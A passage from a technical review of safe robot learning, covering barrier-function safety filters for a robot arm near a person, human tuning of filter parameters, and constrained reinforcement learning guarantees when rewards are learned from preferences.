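d²h/dt² + k₂·dh/dt + k₁·h ≥ 0

With k₁ and k₂ both set to 4, this amounts to applying the rate of 2 per second twice. It keeps the gripper outside the limit if the arm starts within the old speed cap, which is again 0.6 metres per second when 0.3 metres remain. Parma and colleagues instead define h as the smallest distance that would occur during an emergency stop, minus a margin of 25 centimetres.

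Even a valid condition can require more deceleration than the motors can deliver. An arm whose speed follows the cap as it slows must decelerate at α times its speed. With α = 2 and a speed of 0.6 m/s, that is 1.2 m/s², well within the limit of 2.5 m/s². With α = 4, the arm could keep moving at 1 m/s until it had 25 cm to spare, but it would then need to decelerate at 4 m/s², and no available command would satisfy the filter.

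Control engineers are still working on ruling this out. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests for choosing a rate that the motors can support, and identify conflicts that no choice of rate can remove. For filters with one safety constraint, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test of whether any safe command exists at a given moment. Their algorithm finds the best safe command in at most twice as many steps as there are motors, so engineers can tell whether the software failed or no safe command existed. When Parma and colleagues' filter has no solution, the arm brakes as hard as it can, which is sensible, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

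The distance to spare also shrinks when the person leans forward. If they lean in at 0.2 metres per second with 0.3 metres to spare, the arm's speed limit falls from 0.6 to 0.4 metres per second. If they lunge at 1.6 metres per second, the human speed in Parma and colleagues' baseline, they close the 0.3 metres in half a second, even if the arm retreats at its top speed of 1 metre per second. No filter can prevent that, so any guarantee about people needs an assumption about how fast they move. Parma and colleagues assume that the person's acceleration stays constant during the predicted stop. They rely on the 25-centimetre margin to cover errors from this assumption, and recalculate 500 times a second.

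The choice of barrier also strongly affects how much work the robot does. In 15,000 simulated seconds near a moving person, the arm completed 41 laps of its task under the usual industrial speed rule. With a plain barrier filter it completed 994, but made large detours. A second barrier controller, which could slow the arm along its path and limited how far the arm could stray from it, reduced the average path error by 63% compared with the plain filter.

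### Allowing for disturbances and sensing errors

Motors never follow commands exactly, and this disturbance may push the robot slightly out of the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, prove a limit on how far it can be pushed. A robot that stays within such a limit is called *input-to-state safe*.

The filter adds a correction to the barrier condition. Let q be the strength with which the command affects h, and let δ be the largest disturbance to the command. The corrected filter requires the predicted change to satisfy

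dh/dt ≥ −α·h + φ·q²

where φ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The disturbance can lower the true dh/dt by at most q·δ. Whatever the value of q, the quantity φ·q² − q·δ is never less than −δ²/(4φ). The true dh/dt is therefore at least −α·h − δ²/(4φ), and a robot that starts in the safe set can leave it by no more than

permitted intrusion = δ² / (4·φ·α)

Suppose the arm's actual speed can differ from the commanded speed by 0.1 metres per second, and α is 2. In the handover example q is 1, because each metre per second of approach reduces h by a metre per second. Without the correction, the gripper could go 5 centimetres past the limit. Setting φ to 0.05 reduces this to 2.5 centimetres, and lowers the speed cap from 0.6 to 0.55 metres per second when the gripper has 0.3 metres to spare. Engineers can then recover the original 10-centimetre limit by programming a limit of 12.5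 centimetres.

Doubling the disturbance permits four times the intrusion, because the disturbance is squared. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) develops a version with an adjustable correction, and *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) applies input-to-state safety to industrial robots.

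Errors in sensing need a separate correction, because the filter may be calculating h from the wrong position. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) makes the condition stricter by a + b·‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the size of the command. The term a covers errors in h itself, and b·‖v‖ covers errors in the direction of the danger, which matter more when the robot moves faster.

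Suppose a camera locates the face to within 2 centimetres. The error in α·h is up to 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so a must be at least 0.04. At the closest permitted distance of 10 centimetres, the same camera error can change the direction to the face by about 0.2 radians, so b must be about 0.2. With 0.3 metres to spare, these corrections lower the speed cap from 0.6 to (0.6 − 0.04)/1.2, or about 0.47 metres per second. A value of 0.05 for b would be enough at that distance, because the camera error changes the direction much less from further away, but b is a single number that must cover the worst case. Adding the disturbance correction lowers the cap to about 0.43. Each correction is reasonable separately, but together they reduce the permitted speed by more than a quarter.

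### Letting a person tune the filter

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) faced a more severe form of this problem with a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles to a goal. They used both kinds of correction, which gave their filter four parameters: the rate α, the disturbance correction φ and the two sensing corrections a and b. They asked a person to judge the balance between caution and progress because they had no formula for it.

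The filter used a simple model of the robot's position, heading, forward speed and turning speed. It sent a velocity command 20 times a second to a separate walking controller, which ran 1,000 times a second. The disturbance δ accounted for the difference between the commanded velocity and the robot's actual velocity. For each obstacle, h was the clearance minus a term that grew as the robot turned to face the obstacle.

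Their learning algorithm, SA-LineCoSpar, is a safety-aware version of the method from the six-setting exoskeleton study. Each setting is a combination of values for the four parameters, chosen from a grid of 13,310 combinations.

1. It picks three settings at random. The robot runs them, and the person compares their performance and labels each one "safe" or "unsafe".
2. A Gaussian process combines the comparisons and labels into a single utility estimate r̂ with an error bar σ.
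3. As in that exoskeleton study, the candidates are the settings already tried and those near a random line through the best one so far.
4. It keeps only the candidates in the *region of interest*, which are those that satisfy r̂ + λ·σ > β.
5. It picks three of these by Thompson sampling, the robot runs them, and the process repeats from step 2.

Cosner and colleagues set λ to −0.5 and the threshold β to 0. With an error bar of 0.5, a setting needs an estimated utility above 0.25 to pass. This is more cautious than the optimistic test in Li and colleagues' exoskeleton study, but only mildly. If the utility model is right, there is a 31% chance that the person would consider a setting that just passes unsafe. In simulations on artificial utility functions, averaged over 50 runs, lower values of λ led to fewer unsafe trials and only slightly slower learning.

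This level of risk would be unacceptable if "unsafe" meant a broken robot. Cosner and colleagues argue that here it means only undesirable, because the filter is always running and any positive values of its four parameters provide some protection. This argument is fair for a small robot walking at up to 0.3 metres per second. But their search grid also included zero for φ, a and b, and when φ is zero the formula for permitted intrusion gives no limit.

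The person first judged three settings in each of 30 iterations in simulation, where the researchers shifted the measured obstacle positions by 10 centimetres to imitate sensing errors. Learning continued on the real robot for 7 iterations indoors and then 3 on grass, stopping each time when the person was satisfied. That makes 120 trials, 30 of them on hardware. For comparison, the researchers also calculated a cautious setting from worst-case estimates. The last column of the table gives the permitted intrusion for a disturbance of size 1, the value they used to plot this bound.

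| Setting | α | φ | a | b | Permitted intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case calculation | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0651 | 0.485 | 0.25 |
| Choice after simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.14 |
| Choice after indoor trials | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Final choice outdoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The robot with the worst-case setting stayed safe but never reached the goal. Its large b penalizes movement in every direction, even past an obstacle or away from it. With the setting reached through the person's choices, the robot walked between the obstacles. Cosner and colleagues report only minor safety violations in the simulated trials during tuning. This is good evidence that a person can find a useful setting in a modest number of trials. The study doesn't measure how often the final setting would fail, and it describes a single course of tuning.

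### Why the intrusion figures are not guaranteed

The intrusion figures are roughly in metres, but an intrusion isn't always a collision, because a robot facing an obstacle has more clearance than h indicates. A disturbance of size 1 is also pessimistic, because the controller limited commands to 0.3 metres per second forwards and 0.4 radians per second of turning, a combined size of 0.5. If the disturbance were no larger than that, the outdoor figure would fall from 0.50 to about 0.13.

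Even so, Cosner and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee any of these figures for the settings the person chose. It requires a and b to be at least certain minimum values, which depend on the sensing error and on how sharply h and its slope change when an obstacle moves. The worst-case calculation put the minimum for b at 0.485, but the largest b in the search grid was 0.05, so no setting the person could choose met the theorem's requirement.

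When b is too small, the filter can approve a command that meets the condition for the measured obstacle but breaks it for the real one. In the handover example, a filter with a and b at zero would let the gripper come to 10 centimetres from the face's measured position. If the camera is wrong by 2 centimetres, the true distance could be 8 centimetres. The intrusion formula doesn't cover this measurement error, because it accounts for errors in following commands.

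A larger a can sometimes make up for a smaller b, because the proof only needs the total correction, a + b·‖v‖, to be large enough for the commands the robot uses. If those commands are no larger than 0.5, setting a about 0.24 above its minimum could offset a shortfall of 0.47 in b. Cosner and colleagues don't make this argument, and the minimum for a is uncertain because it grows with α and the sensing error. At the final α of 5, an a of 0.4 can cover an error of at most 8 centimetres in an obstacle's position, and an error that large would leave nothing to offset the small b.

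*POLAR*, a later paper by Tucker and colleagues, says this kind of tuning can find settings people like "while still preserving safety guarantees". The original study more accurately describes its approach as relaxing the requirements of a provably safe controller. *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Janwani, Daş and colleagues, 2023) adds that the quadruped's filter did not formally account for limits on its commands, so it might have had no solution in some states. Cosner and colleagues treated such cases as unsafe.

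More generally, a person watching a trial can't see most of what these parameters do. If a large φ makes the robot timid, the person sees that at once, but the benefit of a large φ appears only when a large disturbance occurs. If none of the trials includes one, all the feedback favours a smaller φ. The user's choice of φ fell from 0.6 indoors to 0.1 on grass, where a walking robot would probably slip more. The user may have judged the robot's behaviour on grass sensibly, or may have chosen a lower φ only because nothing went wrong in nine outdoor trials.

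### Personalizing a force that the operator can ignore

*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) also lets people reshape a barrier filter, but the filter only warns the operator, who flies a drone with a hand-held stylus. The filter calculates the safe command closest to the operator's, and the stylus pushes back with a force proportional to the difference between the two. The drone still follows the operator's command.

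After a flight, the operator replays the recording and makes the force stronger or weaker at a few moments, without changing its direction. A Gaussian process extends these corrections to the rest of the flight, returning to the original force where there are no corrections nearby. The software then adjusts the gains k₁ and k₂ in the acceleration condition until the filter produces forces close to the corrected ones. It can learn separate gains for different kinds of obstacle.

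In a simulated flight, learning one pair of gains for all obstacles reduced the mean squared error in the force by 19.4%. Learning separate pairs for the two kinds of obstacle that mattered most to the operator reduced it by 23.1%. More than three quarters of the error remained in both cases, partly because a few fixed gains can't reproduce corrections that varied from moment to moment. In a flight with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third. After learning, the forces followed that pattern. Zhang and Tron present this flight as a demonstration, not a measurement, because the operator could not fly exactly the same path twice.

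Removing the warning for one obstacle doesn't break any guarantee, because an operator could always have ignored the stylus and hit the obstacle. The same learned gains would be risky in a filter that controlled the robot. Zhang and Tron require the gains to be positive and below a maximum, which makes h settle eventually but doesn't keep it above zero on the way. For example, if the arm starts at rest with 0.3 metres to spare, and k₁ is 4 but k₂ is only 1, the filter would allow the gripper to swing 13 centimetres past the 10-centimetre limit and hit the face. To prevent this, a filter needs conditions that a warning system doesn't: k₂² must be at least 4·k₁, and the arm must start slowly enough.

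### Which parameters can people set?

People can safely tune a filter if the safety proof holds for every setting they can choose. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a discrete-time filter in which a number s, between 0 and 1, limits the share of the remaining margin that the robot may use up in one step. If s is 0.1 and the arm has 30 centimetres to spare, it may come at most 3 centimetres closer to the limit in the next step. If s is 1, it may go straight to the limit. The margin stays non-negative for every value in the range, so a person could choose any value for which the motors can satisfy the filter.

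Janwani and colleagues use the driver's preferences to choose between manoeuvres rather than between numbers. Their tracked robot has three backup manoeuvres for avoiding an obstacle, such as turning away and driving forwards. The filter allows a command only if the current backup manoeuvre could still bring the robot to safety afterwards, within the limits of its motors. A neural network, trained on about 19,000 labelled data points, predicts which manoeuvre the driver would want. It was right 97% of the time, but safety doesn't depend on its accuracy, because the robot switches manoeuvres only if the new one also passes the check. A wrong prediction may take the driver on an unwanted detour. The hardware test used a stationary traffic cone, so it doesn't show whether the method works around moving people.

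The same principle gives a condition for each of the parameters discussed above.

| What the person adjusts | What keeps the guarantee intact |
|---|---|
| The reward or the proposed command | Nothing further, since the filter checks every command |
| The rate α | The motors can deliver the braking that the rate requires |
| The disturbance correction φ | φ·α is at least δ² / (4 × the largest acceptable intrusion) |
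| The sensing corrections a and b | Both stay above their proven minimum values |
| Extra distance beyond the limit | The filter still has a solution |
| The backup manoeuvre | The new manoeuvre passes the safety check before the switch |
| The strength of a warning force | A separate filter controls the robot |

If engineers had limited the quadruped's intrusion to 0.14 for a disturbance of size 1, the product φ·α would have had to be at least about 1.8. The algorithm could not have offered the final outdoor choice, which has a product of 0.5. It could have offered the same α of 5 with a φ of 0.4, which gives an intrusion of 0.125. The person would still have had many settings to choose from, although some might have made the robot too cautious to reach the goal. In that case the engineers would need better sensors or a more accurate walking controller, because the person's feedback cannot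 reduce the disturbance.

The condition must also change with the surroundings. If the legs follow commands half as accurately on grass as indoors, δ doubles, and φ·α must be four times as large to keep the same limit on intrusion.

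## What does constrained reinforcement learning promise while the reward is unknown or changing?

A barrier filter needs a model of the robot good enough to check every command. Reinforcement learning often starts without one, so the robot has to learn from experience which behaviour is safe. Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm as a number and limits the expected total harm in each run. If the robot starts with a policy that engineers already know is safe, this limit can hold even while the reward is unknown or changes from one run to the next. But the limit applies only to an average, so a single handover can still hurt someone.

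### A budget on average cost

In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward of an episode, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the budget. For the arm, an episode is one handover. Suppose its cost is 1 if the contact force exceeds 20 newtons at any point and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of exceeding the limit. A budget of 0.2 is far too lenient for a real person, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

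A policy that exactly meets this budget will exceed 20 newtons in about 10 of 50 handovers. The chance of no violation in all 50 is about 1 in 70,000, yet the policy satisfies the constraint. Even if the cost measures severity, as the number of newtons above the limit, a budget of 0.2 newtons still permits one handover in 500 to exceed the limit by 100 newtons.

Costs can also offset one another within a handover. If each of ten steps has a cost between 0 and 1, and the total budget is 1, or 0.1 per step, then nine harmless steps and one with a cost of 1 fit the budget exactly. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up only the amount by which each step exceeds its limit, here 0.9, so harmless steps cannot cancel a dangerous one. Their algorithm also works backwards from the unsafe states to find states where every action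 might lead to danger, such as when an arm is already moving too fast to stop. But it starts without a safe policy and initially treats every state as safe, so it learns partly by making mistakes. The total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and they prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in this setting.

### Why rescaling the reward breaks the budget

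The most common way to train under a budget is the *Lagrangian method*, which subtracts a price for going over it:

J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The price λ is called the *multiplier*. Unlike a fixed penalty, it changes during training. After each policy update, the software sets

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (J_C − d))

so the price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the arm can choose between a fast handover with an expected cost of 0.5 and a slow one with an expected cost of 0, and the learned reward is higher by 1 for the fast one. Subtracting the cost penalty leaves the fast handover an advantage of 1 − 0.5·λ, so the arm prefers the slow one when the multiplier λ is above 2. With a step size of 0.1, each update on the fast handover raises the multiplier by 0.03, and each update on the slow one lowers it by 0.02. The multiplier therefore stays near 2,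 and the arm uses the fast handover about 40% of the time. The average cost then meets the budget of 0.2, but each fast handover still has an expected cost of 0.5.

Now suppose the software refits the reward model, and the reward gap between the two handovers grows from 1 to 3. The person still prefers the fast one, and the best policy within the budget has not changed, but the multiplier must now reach 6 to deter the arm from using the fast handover. Starting from 2 and rising by 0.03 per update, the multiplier takes about 134 updates to get there, and the arm is over budget in all of them. With one handover per update, about 67 of those handovers would exceed 20 newtons.

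Rewards learned from comparisons are prone to such rescaling because comparisons determine utility gaps only relative to the assumed noise. Refitting the same answers while assuming three times as much noise can triple every gap. The gaps also grow during normal learning, since the estimates start at zero and move apart as answers arrive.

A larger step size shortens the delay:

| Step size | Updates over budget after the gap grows from 1 to 3 | Updates of needless caution after it shrinks back to 1 |
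|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,334 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 134 | 200 |
| 1 | 14 | 20 |

However, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that updating the multiplier in very large steps made it swing between extremes and reduced the final reward. They also note that existing convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. This implies that many policies may exceed the safety limit before the multiplier takes full effect.

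A long safe period can also lead to violations later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier can fall once the policy has become conservative. If the person's answers favour the slow handover for a while, the multiplier drops from 2 to 0 within 100 updates. When later answers favour the fast handover again, with a gap of 1, the arm exceeds its budget for 67 updates before the multiplier is back at 2.

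Stooke and colleagues propose two remedies. The first adds one term that responds to the current excess cost and another that responds when the cost is rising. The plain method overshot the budget or oscillated in most of their simulated robot tasks, and the extra terms reduced this. The second remedy multiplies the cost's influence on each update by the ratio of the reward gradient to the cost gradient. In the handover example, the corresponding ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 before the refit and 3/0.5 = 6 after it, so reward and cost balance at a multiplier of 1 both times. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 10 or 0.1, learning with this correction went almost exactly as before.

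This solves the problem of a pure change of scale, but a multiplier that has fallen to zero still has to rise again. Researchers are also still working on how to control the multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports pronounced oscillations in the standard methods and presents a more stable method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces oscillations with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but leaves tests on real robots to future work.

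### Staying within budget from the first episode

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, keep every episode within budget by starting from a baseline policy with a known expected cost below the limit. In each episode, their algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates the robot's dynamics, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
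2. It adds an error bar to the estimated costs, which gives a pessimistic cost for every policy.
3. If the baseline's pessimistic cost is still above the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, the robot runs the baseline.
4. Otherwise, the algorithm considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, and the robot runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

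If the slow handover is the baseline, the midpoint is 0.1. The arm repeats the slow handover until the handover's pessimistic cost falls below 0.1. It may then run a medium-speed policy with an estimated cost of 0.08 and an error bar of 0.1, because the total of 0.18 is within the limit. If the error bar were 0.15, the total would be 0.23 and the algorithm would reject the policy.

With high probability, every policy the robot runs has an expected cost within the budget, and the total shortfall in reward grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. As in StageOpt, the reward does not affect what is considered safe. It is used only in step 4, and rescaling it causes no problems because there is no multiplier to readjust.

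The proof achieves this by using very wide error bars. Even with one state, two actions, one step per episode, 10,000 planned handovers and a 1% allowed chance of failure, the arm would have to perform about 6,900 slow handovers before it could try anything else. Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for cases where engineers know that a safe policy exists but don't have one. It keeps the total violation below a fixed limit however long learning lasts, but episodes under budget can offset episodes over it in that total.

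Liu and colleagues assume the reward is unknown but fixed, but people's preferences drift, and a learned reward changes with every batch of answers. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) allow the reward to change in any way from one episode to the next. They prove that a learner with a known safe baseline can still meet the constraints in every episode, with high probability.

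Their method tosses a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the baseline and a new policy. If w is the new policy's pessimistic cost, b is the baseline's cost and d is the budget, the baseline's probability is

(w − d) / (w − b)

For the fast handover, where w is 0.5, this gives a baseline probability of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The arm runs the slow handover 60% of the time and the fast one 40%, for an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. When nothing is known about a policy, w is 1 and the baseline's probability is 0.8, so the arm may try an untested handover one time in five, starting with the first episode.

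The coin toss satisfies the theorem because the expected cost averages over both outcomes, but that average doesn't protect the person once the coin has selected the untested policy. The policies in Liu and colleagues' algorithm can also choose actions at random, so they too can include a dangerous action if its probability is low enough. A safety filter that checks every command doesn't allow this kind of averaging.

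Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce the cost of starting from a poor baseline. Let m be the baseline's margin below the budget and ρ the largest margin that any policy achieves. They first tighten the analysis of the earlier method, so that its loss of reward over T episodes grows as √T/m. Their new algorithm searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 and then uses it as the baseline, which reduces the loss to

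√T/ρ + 1/(m·ρ)

If the original baseline has an expected cost of 0.19 and the best policy has a cost of 0, m is 0.01 and ρ is 0.2. Over 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, the bound on the loss falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The first bound guarantees nothing, since each handover can lose at most 1. The paper also proves that no algorithm that stays within budget can improve on this formula by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The search for a better baseline uses only costs, so changes in the person's preferences don't affect it.

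The guarantee about reward is weaker than it may sound, because Zuo and Stradi compare the learner with the best single policy for the whole run, chosen in hindsight. If the person likes slow handovers for the first half and fast ones for the second, the learner is measured against one compromise policy, not against a robot that adapts to the change. The learner also receives numerical losses for its actions, not preference comparisons.

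Unlike the reward, the costs can vary only at random around fixed averages. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) cites an earlier proof that if the constraint can change arbitrarily, no learner can keep both its loss of reward and its total violation small relative to the number of episodes. StageOpt also requires the constraint to stay fixed, however much the person's preferences drift.

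### Exploring with no reward at all

Exploring without a reward separates safety from reward most completely. In *reward-free* reinforcement learning, the robot first explores to learn how its actions change the state, and receives a reward function only afterwards. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) shows that such exploration also provides enough information to plan under constraints, but its method puts no safety limit on the exploration itself.

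*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds that limit. Its method, SWEET, needs a cost function, a budget and a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a known margin κ. SWEET estimates the robot's dynamics from the data so far and computes an uncertainty U(π) for every policy π. U(π) is an upper bound on the model's error in predicting that policy's total cost, or its total reward under any reward function whose total per episode is between 0 and 1.

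The *empirical safe policy set* contains the policies that SWEET may run. In the version for small problems, it is

- the baseline alone, while the baseline's estimated cost plus U is at least the budget minus κ/2;
- every policy whose estimated cost plus U is within the budget, once the model is more accurate than that.

Suppose the budget is 0.2 and engineers know that the slow handover's cost is at most 0.1, so κ is 0.1. The arm repeats the slow handover until its estimated cost plus U falls below 0.15. After that, SWEET repeatedly runs whichever policy in the set has the largest uncertainty, updates the model and recomputes the set. It stops when the largest uncertainty is below a threshold.

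The theorem guarantees with high probability that every policy run during exploration has an expected cost within the budget. Afterwards, without further trials, SWEET can take any reward function and compute a policy within ε of the best one that satisfies the constraint. The constraint at this stage can differ from the one used during exploration, as long as some policy satisfies it with a margin.

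For the seated person, this means the arm could finish exploring before anyone answered a question about preferences. If the person later changed their mind, the software could compute a new policy from the same data. That policy would be within ε of optimal for the learned reward, so errors in that reward still matter. If the learned reward misjudges each policy's value by at most η, the final policy's value is within ε + 2η of that of the policy the person would truly like best. With ε at 0.05 and η at 0.1, the shortfall could be as much as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the expected cost would still satisfy the constraint.

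**How safe trials provide information about unsafe policies.** A new reward could favour any policy, so SWEET must reduce uncertainty about all of them, including those it may not run. The proof relies on mixtures, in which the robot runs a dangerous policy rarely and the baseline otherwise. A mixture may fit the budget even when the policy is too dangerous to run every time. Because of U's shape, the mixture keeps at least a proportional share of the dangerous policy's uncertainty. If uncertainty is low for every permitted mixture, it must therefore be limited for the dangerous policy too. In the example, the dangerous policy's uncertainty is at most 40 times the stopping threshold, so SWEET sets the threshold low enough to keep that uncertainty acceptably small.

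"Zero violation" here means that the arm stays within its budget for fast handovers, not that it never performs one. It may have to perform one occasionally to find out what happens. In a second version of SWEET, for robots with too many states to list, the robot replaces its usual action with a random one at up to two steps in each exploratory episode, with a probability of κ/6 each time. When κ is 0.1, these random actions raise the expected cost by at most 0.033. The method reserves that much of the budget for them, but a random motor command near someone's hand could still be dangerous.

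Huang and colleagues describe the extra episodes needed for safe exploration as a constant factor. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, unconstrained exploration needs about H·S²·A/ε² episodes, and safe exploration has the same dependence on S, A and H. But the constant depends on the safety margins and can be large. The table uses an ε of 0.05, a κ of 0.1 and a safest policy with a cost of 0, and leaves out the constants and logarithms that the theoretical bounds omit.

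| Task | Episodes relative to unconstrained exploration |
|---|---|
| No safety limit | 1 |
| Safe exploration, then planning without a constraint | about 31 |
| Safe exploration, then planning under a different constraint with a margin of 0.2 | about 630 |

With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, even the unconstrained formula gives 200 million handovers, more than a physical arm could perform. SWEET proves that this kind of safe exploration doesn't need the reward, but it isn't practical for a robot that serves one person.

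The theorems also cover only two kinds of model. In the first, the states and actions are few enough to count. In the second, called *low-rank*, a short list of hidden features determines how every action changes the state, and the true features must belong to a set of candidates that the learner already has. The learner must also know the cost of every state and action. For the arm, it must know in advance which states involve more than 20 newtons and be uncertain only about how the arm gets into them. If people have to supply the cost function, exploration is no longer independent of their judgement.

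Xiong and colleagues also have a reward-free algorithm that limits the violation at each step and needs no baseline policy. Its definition of harm is stricter, but it permits some violations while it learns which states are dangerous.

### A multiplier driven by people's judgements

In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) learn about both the reward and the constraint from people. "Primal-dual" means that the algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier together, as in the Lagrangian method. People compare pairs of runs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the algorithm uses their answers to update the policy. They also judge single runs as harmful or harmless, and the algorithm uses those judgements to update the multiplier.

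Only the judgements of single runs show where the limit lies. If 27% of evaluators call a run harmless, a logistic model of their answers puts the run 1 unit on the wrong side of the limit, and the multiplier rises. If 73% do, the model puts it 1 unit on the right side, and the multiplier falls.

They prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, apart from errors caused by having too few evaluators and by cutting runs short. Because the guarantee on violations applies to the average over all updates, cautious later policies can offset harmful early ones. This makes it weaker than the guarantee for Chen and colleagues' safe method for human feedback, which covers every policy used in training.

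The theorem needs three assumptions that matter for a robot:

- The formulas that turn utilities into people's answers must be known exactly. This fixes the scale of the reward, so the rescaling problem disappears by assumption.
- Some policy must satisfy the constraint with a margin, and the learner needs a figure for that margin to set an upper limit on the multiplier.
- The first of the paper's two algorithms must be able to start a run from any state with any action. A simulator can do this, but a physical arm can't safely start with the cup already pressed hard against someone's hand.

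The experiment used simulated answers on an artificial problem with 10 states and 4 actions, and did not involve a robot. With 64 evaluators, the first algorithm needs at least 5,184 answers per update. Increasing the number of evaluators from 16 to 64 improved the reward, but increasing it to 256 barely improved it further. The number of evaluators had little effect on the constraint violation.

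The second algorithm compares the current policy with a slightly altered copy and needs as few as three answers from each evaluator per update. But its error shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of updates. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many updates, compared with 100 times as many for the first algorithm.

### Checking a policy on many plausible robots

The sampling-based method that Vignola and colleagues tested on a remote-controlled race car comes closer to practical use. It requires known reward and cost functions, a safe starting policy, an approximate model of the dynamics, and an RKHS norm bound on that model's error.

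The algorithm draws many random versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and trims each one to fit the data so far. It permits a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within a slightly reduced budget under every version. With enough samples, at least one version is very close to the real robot, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy that passes this test is safe. Their proof doesn't use the reward, so it would still hold if people's answers changed the reward between episodes.

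The algorithm picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among the permitted policies that visit enough uncertain situations. It stops when no permitted policy does, because the model is then accurate for all of them. That argument uses only an upper limit on the reward, so engineers should also be able to substitute a new reward within the same limit and plan again without new trials. Unlike SWEET, the algorithm learns only about policies it can reach safely, so a much stricter or looser constraint could require more exploration.

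The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot's state. Suppose that for a one-dimensional state, a random sample has at least an e⁻⁵ chance, or about 0.7%, of being close enough. Then 682 samples give a 99% chance of including a close one. With four dimensions, the minimum chance per sample falls to e⁻²⁰, and the same 99% chance requires about 2 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues call their formula a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

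The car experiment used a group of neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The car ran at 60 control steps per second, and its input had 45 dimensions because it included the last five measurements. In three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and kept its average cost within the budget throughout. A version that checked the cost only against the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training. This is good evidence for checking a policy against several models instead of one, but three repetitions are too few to show much about rare failures. The experiment also didn't test learning the reward from people while the car drove.

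## Does a robot that learns behind a safety filter still find the best safe behaviour?

A safety filter blocks every command it classifies as unsafe, unlike a budget on average cost. Oh and colleagues prove that a robot learning behind an ideal filter can, in the long run, do as well as the best policy that never fails, although many researchers have assumed that filtering makes the robot learn worse behaviour. The proof assumes that the reward never changes and that the filter intervenes only when necessary. But the reward isn't fixed while a robot is still learning what people want, and real filters are rarely ideal.

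### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues add a set of failure states to a Markov decision process, such as every state in which the gripper is within 10 centimetres of the person's face. In this *safety-critical* process, the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that have zero probability of ever reaching a failure state.

Some states are not failures yet but make failure unavoidable, for example when the arm is moving too fast to stop. The *largest safe set* is the set of all states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in that set.

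A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. For the theorem, it doesn't matter which safe action the filter substitutes. In the *filtered process*, the filter is part of the robot's surroundings. The policy proposes an action, and the reward and the next state depend on the action that the robot actually executes. The theorem makes three claims about this process:

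1. A robot that starts in the largest safe set never leaves it, whatever sequence of policies the learning algorithm produces.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with fixed, bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
3. If a policy is within ε of the best in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter gives a result within ε of the best policy that never fails.

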